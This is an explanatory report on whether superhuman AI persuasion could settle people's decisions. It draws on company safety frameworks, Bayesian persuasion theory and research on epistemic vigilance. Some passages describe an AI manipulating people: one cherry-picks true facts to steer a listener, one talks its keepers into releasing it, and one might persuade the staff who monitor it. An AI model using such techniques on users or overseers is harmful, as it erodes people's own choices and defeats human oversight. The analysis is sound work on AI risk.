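# Whether superhuman persuasion could make human choices foregone conclusions

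## What it would mean for a choice to be a foregone conclusion

Superhuman persuasion is the ability to change what people believe or do more effectively than the best human persuaders can under the same conditions. In 2023, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, forecast that AI would achieve this well before it surpassed people in general intelligence, and that "very strange outcomes" might follow, The Decoder reported. One such outcome would be that people still weigh their options and choose, but an AI system determines what they choose. Whether that could happen is a separate question from whether AI can out-argue people.

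A manager has to approve or reject a plan to close a warehouse. She discusses it with an AI system for half an hour, asks some hard questions, gets good answers and approves the plan. Nobody forced her, and she would say the decision was hers. Whether it was a foregone conclusion depends on what she would have done if the same system had spent that half hour arguing for keeping the warehouse open, and she cannot observe that. If she would have rejected the plan, and nearly every manager in her position would have followed the system either way, then the side the system argued for determined the result.

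Persuasion here means changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, without force. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024), El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, many of them at Google DeepMind, define it similarly, as influence that a person can at least theoretically resist. This excludes coercion, such as a threat of bodily harm, but includes both rational persuasion (which works through relevant facts and sound reasons) and manipulation. They count an AI's output as manipulative if it is likely to change someone's beliefs, preferences or behaviour by exploiting mental biases and shortcuts or by misrepresenting information, in a way likely to degrade the person's decision-making.

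The two kinds mix in practice. El-Sayed and colleagues give the example of a fitness coach who cites proven health benefits and also shames the client about their body. Honest argument can also lead to a bad outcome, as when sound reasons convince someone to give a child a nutritious meal and nobody has mentioned the child's allergy. So the manager's case raises two separate questions, which are what means the AI uses and how reliably they work. An AI could lie to her and fail to move her, or it could tell her only carefully selected truths and move her every time. Whether her choice is a foregone conclusion depends on how reliably the influence works, whatever the means. The word "theoretically" in the definition also matters at the extreme, because a choice can stay open in principle even when almost nobody chooses otherwise.

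### Predicting a choice and steering it

A useful measure for this is the steering range, which is how often people pick an option when an AI argues for it minus how often they pick it when the same AI argues against it. The term is not standard in the research literature, but this report uses it to distinguish two things that look alike from outside.

Suppose that 97% of managers approve a plan when the AI argues for it, and 97% also approve when the AI argues against it. Anyone could predict the choice, but the steering range is 0. An AI that recommended approval would have a 97% acceptance record, which would look like strong influence even though its argument made no difference. Now suppose that 42% approve a more contested plan when the AI argues for it and 20% approve when it argues against it. This choice is harder to predict, but the range is 22 points, so the AI has considerable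 influence, though most managers reject the plan either way. The choice would be a foregone conclusion only if the figures were something like 98% and 1%, a range close to 100 points.

A range depends on the choice and the group of people as much as on the persuader. If a manager does not care which of two meeting rooms she gets, a colleague's casual suggestion may have a range near 100, and nobody would worry about it. The interesting claim is about choices in which people have a stake. One figure also may not describe an AI's persuasive power in general, since King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, reports that success in one domain did not predict success in another in Google DeepMind's experiments.

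The yardstick does not measure influence over which options a person sees. An AI that predicts well could pick from ten plans the one that suits its aim and that the manager would approve without any steering. The range for that plan would be 0, yet the AI would have had a large say in what happened. To do this, the AI would need some control over which plans reach the manager.

### Better than every human, or nearly irresistible

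Near-certain persuasion means succeeding with almost anyone, almost every time, even against their interests. This is a much stronger claim than superhuman persuasion. If the best human canvasser in the country visits 1,000 households and gets 40 of them to switch energy supplier, and an AI talking to 1,000 similar households gets 80, the AI is superhuman, but 920 households have not switched. A high success rate doesn't show superhuman skill either, since a stranger who asks passers-by for the time succeeds with nearly all of them. Evidence for superhuman persuasion therefore has to come from comparisons with skilled people, while evidence for near-certain persuasion has to show a very high success rate, including on decisions that people had good reason to resist.

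OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), an early official attempt to grade AI persuasion, considered skill and cost together. It set out how the company would test its models for catastrophic risks, and persuasion was one of four risk categories, alongside cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and model autonomy. Strong persuasion normally takes a lot of human effort, and OpenAI worried that a model could produce everything up to its own skill level at almost no cost.

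| Level | What the model can produce | OpenAI's reason for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Content about as persuasive as a low-quality article | Such articles are common and have little impact |
| Medium | Content about as persuasive as typical human work, such as an op-ed in a reputable outlet or a conversation with a random individual | Similar to hiring a large, very cheap, moderately skilled workforce for politics, marketing or scams |
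| High | Content about as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | Could dramatically affect elections |
| Critical | Content strong enough to convince "almost anyone" to act on a belief that goes against their natural interest | A weapon for controlling nation-states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

The first three levels compare the model with increasingly strong human persuaders. The "change agent" is presumably someone who can shift opinion across a whole nation. The fourth level is instead defined by something close to a success rate. A model could therefore outdo every campaigner alive and still fall in the wide gap between High and Critical, which the scale doesn't name. OpenAI's rationale obscures this by calling the Critical level a "superhuman persuasive threat", as if surpassing the best humans were enough to reach it. A model's level mattered under the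 2023 rules because OpenAI could release only models that scored Medium or below after safeguards, and could continue developing only those that scored High or below.

### What the companies track now

OpenAI took persuasion off that list on 15 April 2025. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Persuasion is also absent from its second list, of risks that still need research, which includes long-range autonomy and models that deliberately underperform on tests. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its Model Spec (its published rules for how models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in Fortune, in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, that OpenAI would stop assessing models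 for this risk before release.

A tracked risk now has to be plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI did not say in its announcement which of these criteria persuasion failed. It may have been measurability. An AI safety researcher outside the company told Goldman and Kahn anonymously that the change was reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is a vaguer danger than help with a biological weapon. Oren Etzioni, who founded a non-profit that fights AI-made disinformation, called the downgrade a mistake given the growing persuasive power of language models. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, objected that it ignored context, since children or people in authoritarian states may be far more exposed than the average user.

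Much of this disagreement seems to be about which level people have in mind. Monitoring after release is a sensible response to Medium and High persuasion, where the likely harm is a campaign that uses many accounts and messages and leaves a pattern investigators can find. It is a poor response to Critical persuasion, because a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their interest might do serious damage in a few private conversations, and it could also persuade the people monitoring it. None of this is evidence that such a model exists or is near.

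OpenAI's safety rules are still changing. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework again because of cyber risks. On 1 September, OpenAI still cited the April 2025 version when it rated its Astra model Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. The Model Spec, which OpenAI now partly relies on, changed in late October. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, human agency is one of the Model Spec's five core values, and models should help users make their own decisions. OpenAI conceded that its current models do not yet fully follow the new text.

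Manipulation has meanwhile reappeared in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, an undated document written to meet European Union and Californian law. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" as one of four systemic risks, with election interference and influence operations as examples. OpenAI describes three tiers of capability each for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. It calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and repeats that monitoring after release may be the better tool.

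Google has gone a little further, adding a harmful-manipulation threshold in September 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), from April, keeps the threshold and also labels it "exploratory". A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", to a degree that could reasonably lead to additional severe harm. Google tests for warning signs, and a model that reached the threshold would need a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, before external release. Google recommends fairly modest security measures, arguing that this kind of harm develops more slowly and that society can defend itself. "Systematically and substantially" is a much lower standard than "almost anyone". A model with a steering range of 30 points on, say, investment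 decisions might well meet it while being far from making anyone's decision a foregone conclusion.

### How to read a percentage-point effect

Quantifying "substantially" requires an experiment. King describes a broadly typical procedure. Google DeepMind recruited over 10,000 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India for nine studies, recorded their initial attitudes, and randomly assigned them to no AI, an AI explicitly instructed to steer them, or an AI without such instructions. The researchers then measured attitudes again and gave participants a chance to act, for instance in a simulated investment. King cautions that behaviour in such a setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

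Experiments include a comparison group because people's answers change even without persuasion, as they reconsider, get tired or guess what the researchers hope to hear. Some use an active control, a group that has the same kind of conversation with an AI about an unrelated, neutral topic, so that chatting with an AI cannot by itself explain the difference. Many ask participants to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. If average agreement rises from 45 to 61 among people who talked to the persuasive AI, and from 45 to 47 in the control group, the effect is 14 percentage points.

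A 14-point shift of this sort is an average, so it doesn't show what share of the participants the AI converted. They could all have moved from 30 to 44 without anyone changing sides, or from 43 to 57, in which case everyone did. The average would also be 14 points if 14 people in every 100 swung from total disagreement to total agreement and the other 86 didn't move.

When the outcome is a choice instead of a rating, the figure is easier to interpret. An effect of 14 points means that, on balance, 14 more people in every 100 picked the option than in the control group. But it still measures persuasion in only one direction. Suppose 90% of managers in a control group approve a plan, and 99% do after the AI argues for it. The effect is only 9 points, although the AI has won over nine in ten of the holdouts. Measuring the AI's power over the decision also requires having it argue against the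 plan. If approval then falls to 80%, the steering range, which is the gap between the two results, is 19 points. If approval falls to 3%, the range is 96 points, and the 9-point effect greatly understates the AI's power.

Average approval rates also don't show how much control the AI has over each person. In the earlier example, 42% of managers approve the plan when the AI argues for it and 20% when it argues against it. If each manager would react in a fixed way to each version, and nobody does the opposite of what the AI urges, then 22% follow the AI in whichever direction it argues, 20% approve regardless and 58% refuse regardless. For that 22%, the decision is already a foregone conclusion. (If some managers do the opposite, more must follow the AI to produce the same totals, up to 42%.) But the same percentages would appear if every manager had a 42% chance of approving after one conversation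 and a 20% chance after the other, and then the AI would fully control nobody.

Researchers cannot tell these two worlds apart from one conversation with each person. They would have to give the same people a series of comparable decisions, randomize which side the AI argues for each time, and check whether the same people always follow it. The difference would not matter to a political campaign that needs a majority, but it would matter to a fraudster who needs a single employee with access to the company's accounts, if he could find out in advance which employee to approach.

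## Why some expect AI to steer people reliably, and what theory allows

A fraudster who needs one employee with access to the accounts has to find a single weak point in a single company. People who expect AI to turn choices into foregone conclusions claim much more, namely that a capable AI could move nearly anyone on nearly any matter. Their argument has three premises:

1. For most people and most choices, some sequence of messages would lead the person to make that choice.
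2. A capable AI could find that sequence, or another that works as well.
3. The AI could deliver it, so that the person would hear it out and not come across something that undid it.

Any one of these could fail while the others hold. Some sentence might exist that would change the warehouse manager's mind, but if it works only because of something her father once said that she has never mentioned to anyone, an AI has little chance of finding it. Or the AI might find it, but she might close the laptop after four minutes, before she is persuaded.

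Small shortfalls also compound. If the right messages exist for 95% of people, an AI finds them for 95% of those, and 95% of those people hear it out, it succeeds with about 86% of people. A steering range near 100 points requires a higher success rate than that, whichever side the AI argues.

### Do the right messages exist?

The first premise, in everyday form, is an old warning about propaganda. Altman repeated it to the economist Tyler Cowen in *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025). Someone once told him never to believe that propaganda doesn't work on him, because "They just haven't found the right thing for you yet." Cowen replied that, as a professor, he finds people pretty hard to persuade. The warning is hard to test, because whenever someone resists a message, a believer can say the right one hasn't been found yet.

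Human persuaders are better evidence. Cult leaders have talked followers into giving up their savings, their families and sometimes their lives, and con artists get money out of careful people. So one person's words can lead another to act against their own interest. But cult leaders also use isolation, group pressure and sometimes drugs. Cult leaders and con artists also choose whom to work on and drop the people who don't respond. An AI that could steer nearly everyone would have to succeed with whoever is making the decision.

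A more careful version of the argument starts from the observation that every gifted persuader fails with most people. Perhaps each one succeeds with a different minority, so that most people are susceptible to someone. An AI that had all of these persuaders' skills and knew which to use on whom would then succeed with most people. This depends on how much the minorities overlap. Suppose 50 gifted persuaders can each win over 3% of the population to some costly choice. If susceptibility to one is independent of susceptibility to the others, 78% of people would be susceptible to at least one of them. If all 50 win over the same trusting 3%, an AI with their combined skills would also win over 3%. The real figure is presumably somewhere in between, and even 78% is well short of near-certain persuasion.

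Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, role-played a confined AI over text chat in the 2000s. He reported that he got some volunteers to let him out even though they had been sure they would refuse. The transcripts are unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell what worked.

### Could an AI find and deliver them?

In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom lists social manipulation as one of six "superpowers", alongside others such as hacking and technology research. He suggests that a system with this skill could recruit human supporters, talk its keepers into releasing it, or persuade governments to adopt a policy. These examples describe what a machine could do if it were skilled enough, but they don't establish that persuasion can go that far.

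Altman's forecast doesn't establish it either. The full text is one sentence long, gives no reasons and concerns only superhuman persuasion. The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces it with its date, 25 October 2023.

The usual proposal is that an AI would search for the right messages. If it could predict a person's reactions, it could try thousands of arguments on a simulation of her, keep the ones that worked, and then talk to her. Many people have left years of posts and messages online that would help it build the simulation. People also have conflicting preferences, and an AI that noticed a conflict within one person could appeal to whichever preference favoured its side. How much personal knowledge helps is an empirical question, which a later section covers.

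Reaching people may be the easiest part of steering them. Altman told Cowen that about 10% of the world used ChatGPT each week, and that people had consistently reported it as the product they trusted most from a big tech company. He was talking about his own company's product, but the number of users is certainly very large. Altman worries less about deliberate manipulation than about the possibility that the whole world will talk to one model that keeps learning from the world and subtly convinces everyone of something by accident. Nobody would then need to search for the right messages. But such a model would not necessarily have a large steering range, because it might push everyone towards one opinion and be unable to push them away from it on request.

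### Would a slight edge be enough?

Some people who discuss AI risk online argue that an AI only slightly better than the best human persuaders could talk to millions of people at once, choose the easiest targets, and keep trying until it succeeded. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opening, and an AI could also wait for one. On this view, nearly irresistible persuasion is the wrong thing to look for.

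A persuader is more likely to succeed if it can try many people. If ten employees each have the access a fraudster needs, and an AI has a 20% chance of persuading each one, it has an 89% chance of persuading at least one. (This assumes the attempts are independent. In practice, the first employee to refuse may warn the others.) The theft is then close to a foregone conclusion, although no single employee's choice is, since each has a steering range of about 20 points and an 80% chance of refusing. This is a good reason to worry about modest persuasive skill, but it doesn't show that an AI could settle what a given person decides. The argument also applies less well when many people have to agree, as in a committee or an election, which a later section covers.

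### Evolution, skill ceilings and feedback

Skeptics have several reasons to doubt that an AI could become so persuasive. One is that human ancestors spent a very long time persuading one another, and those who were good at persuading or at resisting persuasion probably left more descendants. Mathematical ability was not under comparable selection. The best human persuaders may therefore be closer to the limit of what is possible than the best mathematicians are, and AI may overtake people in mathematics long before it does in persuasion.

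The reply is that evolution prepared people to deal with other people, who get tired, forget things and know only a few hundred others well, and not with a speaker that has read a large part of what humans have written. This seems right, but some defences don't depend on who is talking. Ignoring strangers who want something from you, for example, works about as well against a machine as against a salesman.

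Another objection is that skill at persuasion may have a low ceiling. A careful child can play noughts and crosses about as well as anyone, while a tiny group of chess players dominates everyone else. Persuasion might be more like noughts and crosses than it appears. Successful politicians usually rise in one setting at one moment, and much of a salesperson's success comes from finding the right customers and making many attempts. People who expect a higher ceiling point to people like Lyndon Johnson, who seems to have had an extraordinary talent for persuasion, and to the fact that intelligence helps in almost every field.

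Both sides could be right, because when chance affects an outcome, skill can improve the odds without guaranteeing success. A perfect poker player would win money from every human opponent over a year but still lose many hands. If persuasion is like poker, AI could become clearly superhuman at it while many individual attempts fail for reasons no skill can remove, such as the listener's mood or a phone call from her sister.

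The third objection is that an AI gets poorer feedback on persuasion than on a game. A chess program can play millions of games and find out immediately whether it has won. An AI that wants to change one person's mind can't rerun the conversation, and may not find out for weeks whether the change lasted. People also learn to recognise a trick once it becomes common. A company with hundreds of millions of users could get around part of this problem by measuring what works across all of them, or by training a model on simulated people, though the model might then learn tricks that work only on the simulations. Large-scale feedback would teach an AI a lot about people in general but less about what is peculiar to the person it is talking to, which it would also need to understand to persuade them with near certainty. A later section covers experiments in which models are trained to persuade.

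### How far a persuader can move a rational listener

The claim that the right messages exist can also be tested mathematically, at least for an idealised listener. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) study a perfectly rational listener, meaning one who updates her beliefs by Bayes's rule (the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence). They ask whether a persuader can still gain anything when she knows that he chose what to show her in order to influence her.

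Their example is a prosecutor and a judge who both start out believing there is a 30% chance that the defendant is guilty. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 50%, and the prosecutor wants a conviction either way. He decides which forensic tests to run and which witnesses to question, but must by law report the full outcome. The judge always acquits if he doesn't investigate, and she convicts 30% of the time if his investigation always reveals the truth.

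He can do better with an investigation that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and for three in seven innocent ones. Of 100 defendants, it points to guilt for the 30 who are guilty and for 30 of the 70 who are innocent. The judge therefore knows that a defendant with this result has exactly a 50% chance of being guilty, and she convicts. In total, she convicts 60 of the 100, although she knows that 70 are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get as many convictions as possible.

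No investigation could do better than 60%, because there is a general limit on how often a persuader can move a rational listener. Evidence can raise or lower her belief, but on average it has to stay where it started. If she expected the evidence to raise her belief on average, she should have raised it already. Suppose she starts at probability p and acts only once her belief reaches t, and the persuader gets her there in a share q of cases. Those cases contribute at least q × t to the average, and the others contribute at least zero, so q × t can be at most p. The persuader can therefore get her to act with probability at most p/t, which for the judge is 0.3/0.5, or 60%. Kamenica and Gentzkow work through only the 50% threshold, but the same reasoning applies to any other.

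A persuader succeeds much less often with a more demanding listener. Suppose an employee in a finance department thinks there is a 5% chance that an unusual payment request is genuine, and pays only if she is 95% sure. The persuader can get her to pay at most 0.05/0.95, or about 5%, of the time. Out of 1,000 such requests, she would pay at most the 50 genuine ones and two or three fakes.

The formula has no term for the persuader's intelligence, so a superintelligent AI would face the same 5% limit as a human fraudster. Talking for longer doesn't help either. Kamenica (2019) points out in *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design* that a prosecutor gains nothing from being able to investigate further after seeing his first result, because he could have included that step in his original plan. Lying doesn't help, since a rational listener who expects lies discounts what she hears. Kamenica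 and Gentzkow show that a persuader gains at least as much in their setting as in any other form of communication with such a listener, including those that let him lie.

But the same formula gives the persuader a lot of power over people who are nearly undecided. If the judge starts out 45% sure of guilt and convicts at 50%, the prosecutor can get a conviction up to 90% of the time. Someone who wanted an acquittal could say nothing, and she would acquit. A persuader can therefore shift the chance of conviction by as much as 90 points, even when the listener makes no mistakes. So the first premise is roughly true of rational people who are nearly undecided and false of those who start far from the threshold. A nearly undecided person expects to lose little whichever option she picks, but the decision may still be important, such as whether to start a war.

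The limit applies only to information. In Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the persuader can't pay the listener or otherwise change what she stands to gain or lose. Kamenica treats incentives as a separate way of influencing behaviour, and this report's definition of persuasion excludes threats. Some people do count bribery and blackmail as superhuman persuasion, and an AI with money or secrets might achieve a great deal with them. The model also leaves out flattery, affection and fatigue, which may change what a person does without giving her any evidence.

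The model may also not apply to messy real decisions. When an economist applied it to persuasive AI in the forum post *Bayesian persuasion*, a commenter objected that nobody could list all the possible states of the world in practice. That makes the best investigation hard to calculate. The limit is less vulnerable to this objection, because it needs only a starting belief, a threshold, and a listener whose beliefs don't drift in a direction she could have predicted.

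### When the listener does not see the selection

Most of the protection comes from that last condition, which is easy to break. The judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model knows how the prosecutor designed his investigation. Kamenica's everyday example is school grades, which employers can interpret because the school's grading policy is public. In a private conversation with an AI, the listener usually has no such policy to consult, so she has to guess what the AI left out.

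Suppose there are 100 separate pieces of weak evidence about a claim. Thirty favour it, and each of these is 1.2 times as likely to turn up if the claim is true as if it is false. The other 70 count against it just as strongly. The listener starts out believing the claim is 30% likely to be true, which is odds of 3 to 7.

An AI arguing for the claim shows her the 30 favourable items, all of them accurate. If she thinks this is all the evidence, she multiplies her odds by 1.2 thirty times, a factor of about 237, and becomes about 99% confident in the claim. If she had seen all 100 items, the 30 favourable ones would have cancelled 30 of the 70 unfavourable ones, leaving 40 against the claim, and her confidence would have fallen to about 0.03%.

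| What the listener sees, starting from 30% | Her final belief |
|---|---|
| All 100 items | About 0.03% |
| The 30 favourable items, which she takes to be all the evidence | About 99% |
| The 70 unfavourable items, which she takes to be all the evidence | About 0.0001% |
| 30 favourable items, which she knows the AI could have found for almost any claim | About 30% |

If her threshold for acting is anywhere between 1% and 99%, the AI has a steering range of 100 points over her. It can steer her this far without making a false statement, and she reasons correctly from what she saw. The finance employee is in the same position. A fully informed rational employee would pay at most about 5% of the time, but 33 favourable items of this strength, with no unfavourable ones, would raise her confidence from 5% to above 95%.

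As the bottom row of the table shows, she can avoid being misled without seeing the missing items, as long as she realises that the AI could have produced 30 favourable items whether or not the claim was true. The 30 items are then almost no evidence either way, so her belief stays the same. If she also knew that there were 100 items and that the AI would show her every favourable one, seeing only 30 would be strong evidence against the claim.

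The example favours the persuader in several ways. It assumes that the items are independent, but ten favourable articles may all rely on one study, which a careful listener would count once. It also assumes that she neither knows any of the unfavourable evidence already nor looks it up. And few people multiply odds. Real listeners may stop being impressed after the fifth argument, or become suspicious when every argument points the same way. The next section covers what psychologists have found about how people combine evidence.

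### How hard it is to find the right selection

Choosing what to show is easy in this example. Each item has the same weight whatever else the listener hears, so the AI leaves out the unfavourable ones. The choice becomes difficult when facts change one another's meaning. For example, testimony that the defendant was near the scene counts against him until the jury hears that he lives next door.

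Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, treats persuasion as the computing problem of deciding whether some selection from a list of facts would raise a listener's belief in a claim to a given threshold. He shows that this problem is NP-complete, which means that anyone can quickly check whether a proposed selection works, but most computer scientists believe no method can solve every case quickly. With 100 facts there are about 10^30 possible selections.

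The printed proof mistakenly assumes that if no element is common to all the sets in a group, then no two of them overlap. The result still seems to hold, because a different proof works. Suppose that each fact answers some of the listener's doubts but also slightly weakens the claim. Finding a selection of facts that answers every doubt without weakening the claim too much is then a version of set cover, a classic NP-complete problem.

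Wojtowicz argues that people are open to persuasion even when all the relevant information is public, because working out the best case for a conclusion is much harder than recognising a good case once somebody presents it. This partly supports the premise that an AI could find the right messages. An AI could search through far more combinations of public facts than a lawyer could, and so might put together a case that nobody had thought of.

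The theorem also suggests a limit on search, since in the worst cases the work grows exponentially with the number of facts. If an AI tried every combination, doubling its computing power would let it consider only one more fact. But the worst cases may be rare, and a persuader needs only a selection that works, which may be much easier to find than the best one. Wojtowicz notes that cherry-picking is sometimes easy, such as when each fact is a noisy measurement and the persuader can report only the high ones. So the theorem doesn't show whether an AI could usually find a selection that works.

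### Supplying an interpretation instead of facts

A persuader can also succeed when the listener has all the facts. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019; published in the American Economic Review in 2021) studies persuaders who offer a way to interpret what the listener already knows. In its main example, an investor is deciding whether to back an entrepreneur's sixth start-up, knowing that the first two failed and the next three succeeded.

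In the example, the entrepreneur's chance of success has been the same all along, and an investor who knows this should put the next start-up's chance at 57%. The entrepreneur instead suggests that something changed after the second failure, so that only the last three start-ups count, which raises the estimate to 80%. This false story also fits the record better, because two failures followed by three successes have a probability of 8.3% under it and 1.7% under the true one. An investor who picks the story that best fits the facts will therefore pick the false one, even if someone has told her the truth.

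This works because the record is partly random, and a story made up afterwards can treat the randomness as meaningful. More data may not protect the investor, since a longer record gives the entrepreneur more places to claim that things changed. Aina's *Tailored Stories* extends the idea to persuaders who don't know what the listener will see but can offer several interpretations in advance. A politician might tell supporters that a win will prove his popularity and a loss will prove fraud, and they would then believe he was the rightful winner whatever the result.

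These persuaders are also limited, because Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that a listener adopts a story only if it explains the facts at least as well as the one she already has. But a story that explains the facts well makes them unsurprising, and unsurprising facts give her little reason to change her mind. In their example, a persuader claims that a basketball player must be the next LeBron James because he made a free throw, which is not compelling because players make free throws all the time.

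Bayes's rule turns this into a formula much like p/t. If the listener gives a claim probability p, and her own view gave the facts probability d, then no story that fits the facts at least as well as her own view can raise her belief in the claim above p/d. Suppose a fan thinks that one young player in a million is the next LeBron James and that free throws go in 70% of the time. After a young player makes one free throw, no such story can raise the fan's probability that he is the next LeBron above one in 700,000. But if something happens that the listener thought had only a 5% chance, a suitable story could raise her belief in a claim from 5% to certainty. People should therefore be easiest to persuade when events have just surprised them.

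For these results, Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume a fairly credulous listener. She can judge stories but doesn't come up with her own, and she doesn't take into account that the persuader chose his story after seeing the facts. They report that their main results hold, at least qualitatively, when listeners are more suspicious of persuaders with an interest in the outcome.

Competition makes more difference. When several persuaders with different aims interpret the same facts, each has to offer a story that fits the facts better than the others do. Because stories that fit very well hardly change anyone's beliefs, the facts end up changing few minds. An AI that talks to someone privately may face no competitor, unless that person also consults someone else or a different AI.

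## How people screen what they are told

The investor in Schwartzstein and Sunderam's model accepts whichever story best fits the record, whoever tells it. Real people also consider who is talking, how much that person knows and what that person stands to gain, checks that cognitive scientists call epistemic vigilance. If these checks work well, people will often catch an AI that cherry-picks facts or lies, and near-certain persuasion becomes unlikely. If the checks depend on cues that a machine can easily produce, they protect people much less from AI than from one another.

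### Why evolution should have made people hard to fool

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) starts from a conflict of interest between speakers and listeners. A listener wants true and relevant information, while a speaker does best by saying whatever will produce the effect he wants. If speakers regularly exploited listeners, natural selection would remove the habit of listening. Hugo Mercier, a co-author, built his book *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) on this argument. In an interview with the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, he explained it by comparison with cave animals, which can lose their sight when it no longer benefits them. People rely on what others tell them for nearly everything, so listening must have benefited them on average.

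Mercier argues that humans became able to accept far more information than other apes because they got better at checking it. He rejects the idea that people started out gullible and slowly learned suspicion. Chimpanzees, he points out, usually ignore a person who points to show them where something is, because they have little reason to trust one another.

The argument is about averages, so it could hold even if listening harmed some people badly, as long as it benefited people overall. It also concerns the conditions in which people evolved. Mercier's interviewer compared modern persuasion to junk food, which food scientists design to defeat instincts that once served people well. Mercier accepted the comparison but found it reassuring, since most overweight people exceed their calorie needs by only around 10%.

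Philosophers also disagree about how far vigilance explains why speakers are mostly honest. Kourken Michaelian has questioned whether it does, while *Speakers are honest because hearers are vigilant* (Sperber 2013) defends the view that it largely does. This matters for AI because, if people are honest mainly for other reasons, such as conscience or affection, listeners' defences may never have had to be very good, and they would be untested against a speaker without a conscience.

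### Fit with what the listener already believes

*How Gullible Are We?* (Mercier, 2017) reviews evidence from psychology and social science that people check a message's plausibility, the source's competence and goodwill, and the quality of any argument. Plausibility is the most basic check. Sperber and colleagues argue that it takes little effort, because understanding a claim already calls up the beliefs needed to test it. Someone told that there is an elephant in the backyard has to think about elephants and backyards to understand the sentence, and the conflict is then obvious. When a friend says that Gil is 22, a listener who thought Gil was a doctor has to doubt either the friend or her own belief.

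Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, measured how strongly people favour their own side of such a clash. In four experiments, they asked about 300 Americans to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showed each person her own answer beside one presented as another participant's and let her revise it. On ordinary questions, people moved 16% to 23% of the way towards the other answer, depending on the experiment. Someone who had said 60 and saw 80 would end up at about 64. The second answers were the correct figures, so people would have done better to adopt them completely.

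On one or two questions, the researchers also swapped the labels, presenting a participant's own earlier estimate as the other person's and a number she had not chosen for that country as her own. Most people said afterwards that they had not noticed. These people moved only 22% to 39% of the way towards what was really their own answer. So they were not just remembering better reasons for their first estimate, since those reasons would have favoured the supposed advice. Asking people to answer as fast as possible didn't make them more open to advice.

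This is good evidence that bare assertions move people little, at least in a six-minute online task that paid half a dollar. But a small movement can be enough to change the decision of someone who is nearly undecided, like the judge who starts 45% sure of guilt and convicts at 50%. If she gives 20% weight to a flat assurance of guilt, she rises to 56%, and a flat denial given the same weight lowers her to 36%. Trouche and colleagues note that trust and good arguments can overcome this conservatism.

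Exhaustion doesn't seem to stop people from screening what they are told. Mercier told 80,000 Hours that tired or distracted people tend to stop changing their minds altogether. His example is the Korean War, when Chinese and North Korean captors starved, beat and lectured prisoners to convert them to communism. Of the more than 4,000 American prisoners who survived, 21 refused to go home. Mercier thinks that even apparent converts mostly wanted the mistreatment to stop.

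### Who knows, and who means well

Small children already judge competence and goodwill. Sperber and colleagues review studies showing that 16-month-old infants notice when someone misuses a familiar word, and that two-year-olds often try to correct statements they think are false. An abstract on PhilArchive describes two experiments in which children heard one accurate and one inaccurate informant. Most four-year-olds trusted the accurate informant and expected that person to stay accurate, but ignored even the reliable informant when the testimony conflicted with what they had seen. Three-year-olds were less selective.

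Mascaro and Sperber (2009), in *The moral, epistemic, and mindreading components of children's vigilance towards deception*, found that three-year-olds already preferred the testimony of a kind informant to that of a mean one. Children did not understand until age four that what a known liar told them was false, and they kept improving at spotting an intention to deceive through ages four and five.

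Adults judge trustworthiness quickly, though not necessarily accurately. Sperber and colleagues describe a study in which people rated faces after seeing them for a tenth of a second. Their ratings of trustworthiness correlated at 0.73 with ratings that other people made with no time limit, but this does not show whether either set of ratings was accurate. Mercier accepts that nobody can read dishonesty from a person's manner. According to the New York Journal of Books review of *Not Born Yesterday*, he advises listeners to consider how reliable someone has been, how they got their evidence and whether their interests match the listener's. People do adjust for interests in clear cases. For example, poker players don't believe an opponent who advises them to fold, even if he is a friend who is honest elsewhere.

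Arguments can persuade people of claims they find implausible, even from sources they don't trust. Mercier reports that when psychologists give people short logic puzzles with an appealing wrong answer, even those who are very sure of that answer change their minds quite easily once someone explains the right one. He says that Bertrand Russell and David Hilbert did the same with much more at stake, abandoning years of work on the foundations of mathematics when they read Kurt Gödel's proof that their goal was unreachable. The actual history was messier, but the story illustrates that a strong enough argument can overturn a belief that someone badly wants to keep.

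### False beliefs that cost little

Many people nevertheless believe false things. Mercier argues that this is because people are less vigilant about beliefs that have few consequences for them. An employee who sees her boss shredding documents will probably be frightened and keep quiet, or contact a journalist anonymously. Someone who believes that the CIA organised the September 11 attacks will often say so in public without fearing that the CIA will kill him. He may be sincere and very confident, but the belief hardly affects what he does, and it may earn him standing among people who share it.

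If this is right, an AI would find it much easier to get people to profess a strange opinion than to hand over their savings, and evidence of changed opinions would overstate control over decisions. But the distinction could become circular, because whenever someone acts on a false belief, Mercier can say that the belief must have been of the consequential kind. Some false beliefs also do serious harm to the people who hold them. A parent who refuses a vaccine may lose a child to measles, but that harm is uncertain and comes later, so it may not put her on guard when she first hears the claim. Mercier accepts that beliefs can seriously damage a society even when they do no harm to each believer.

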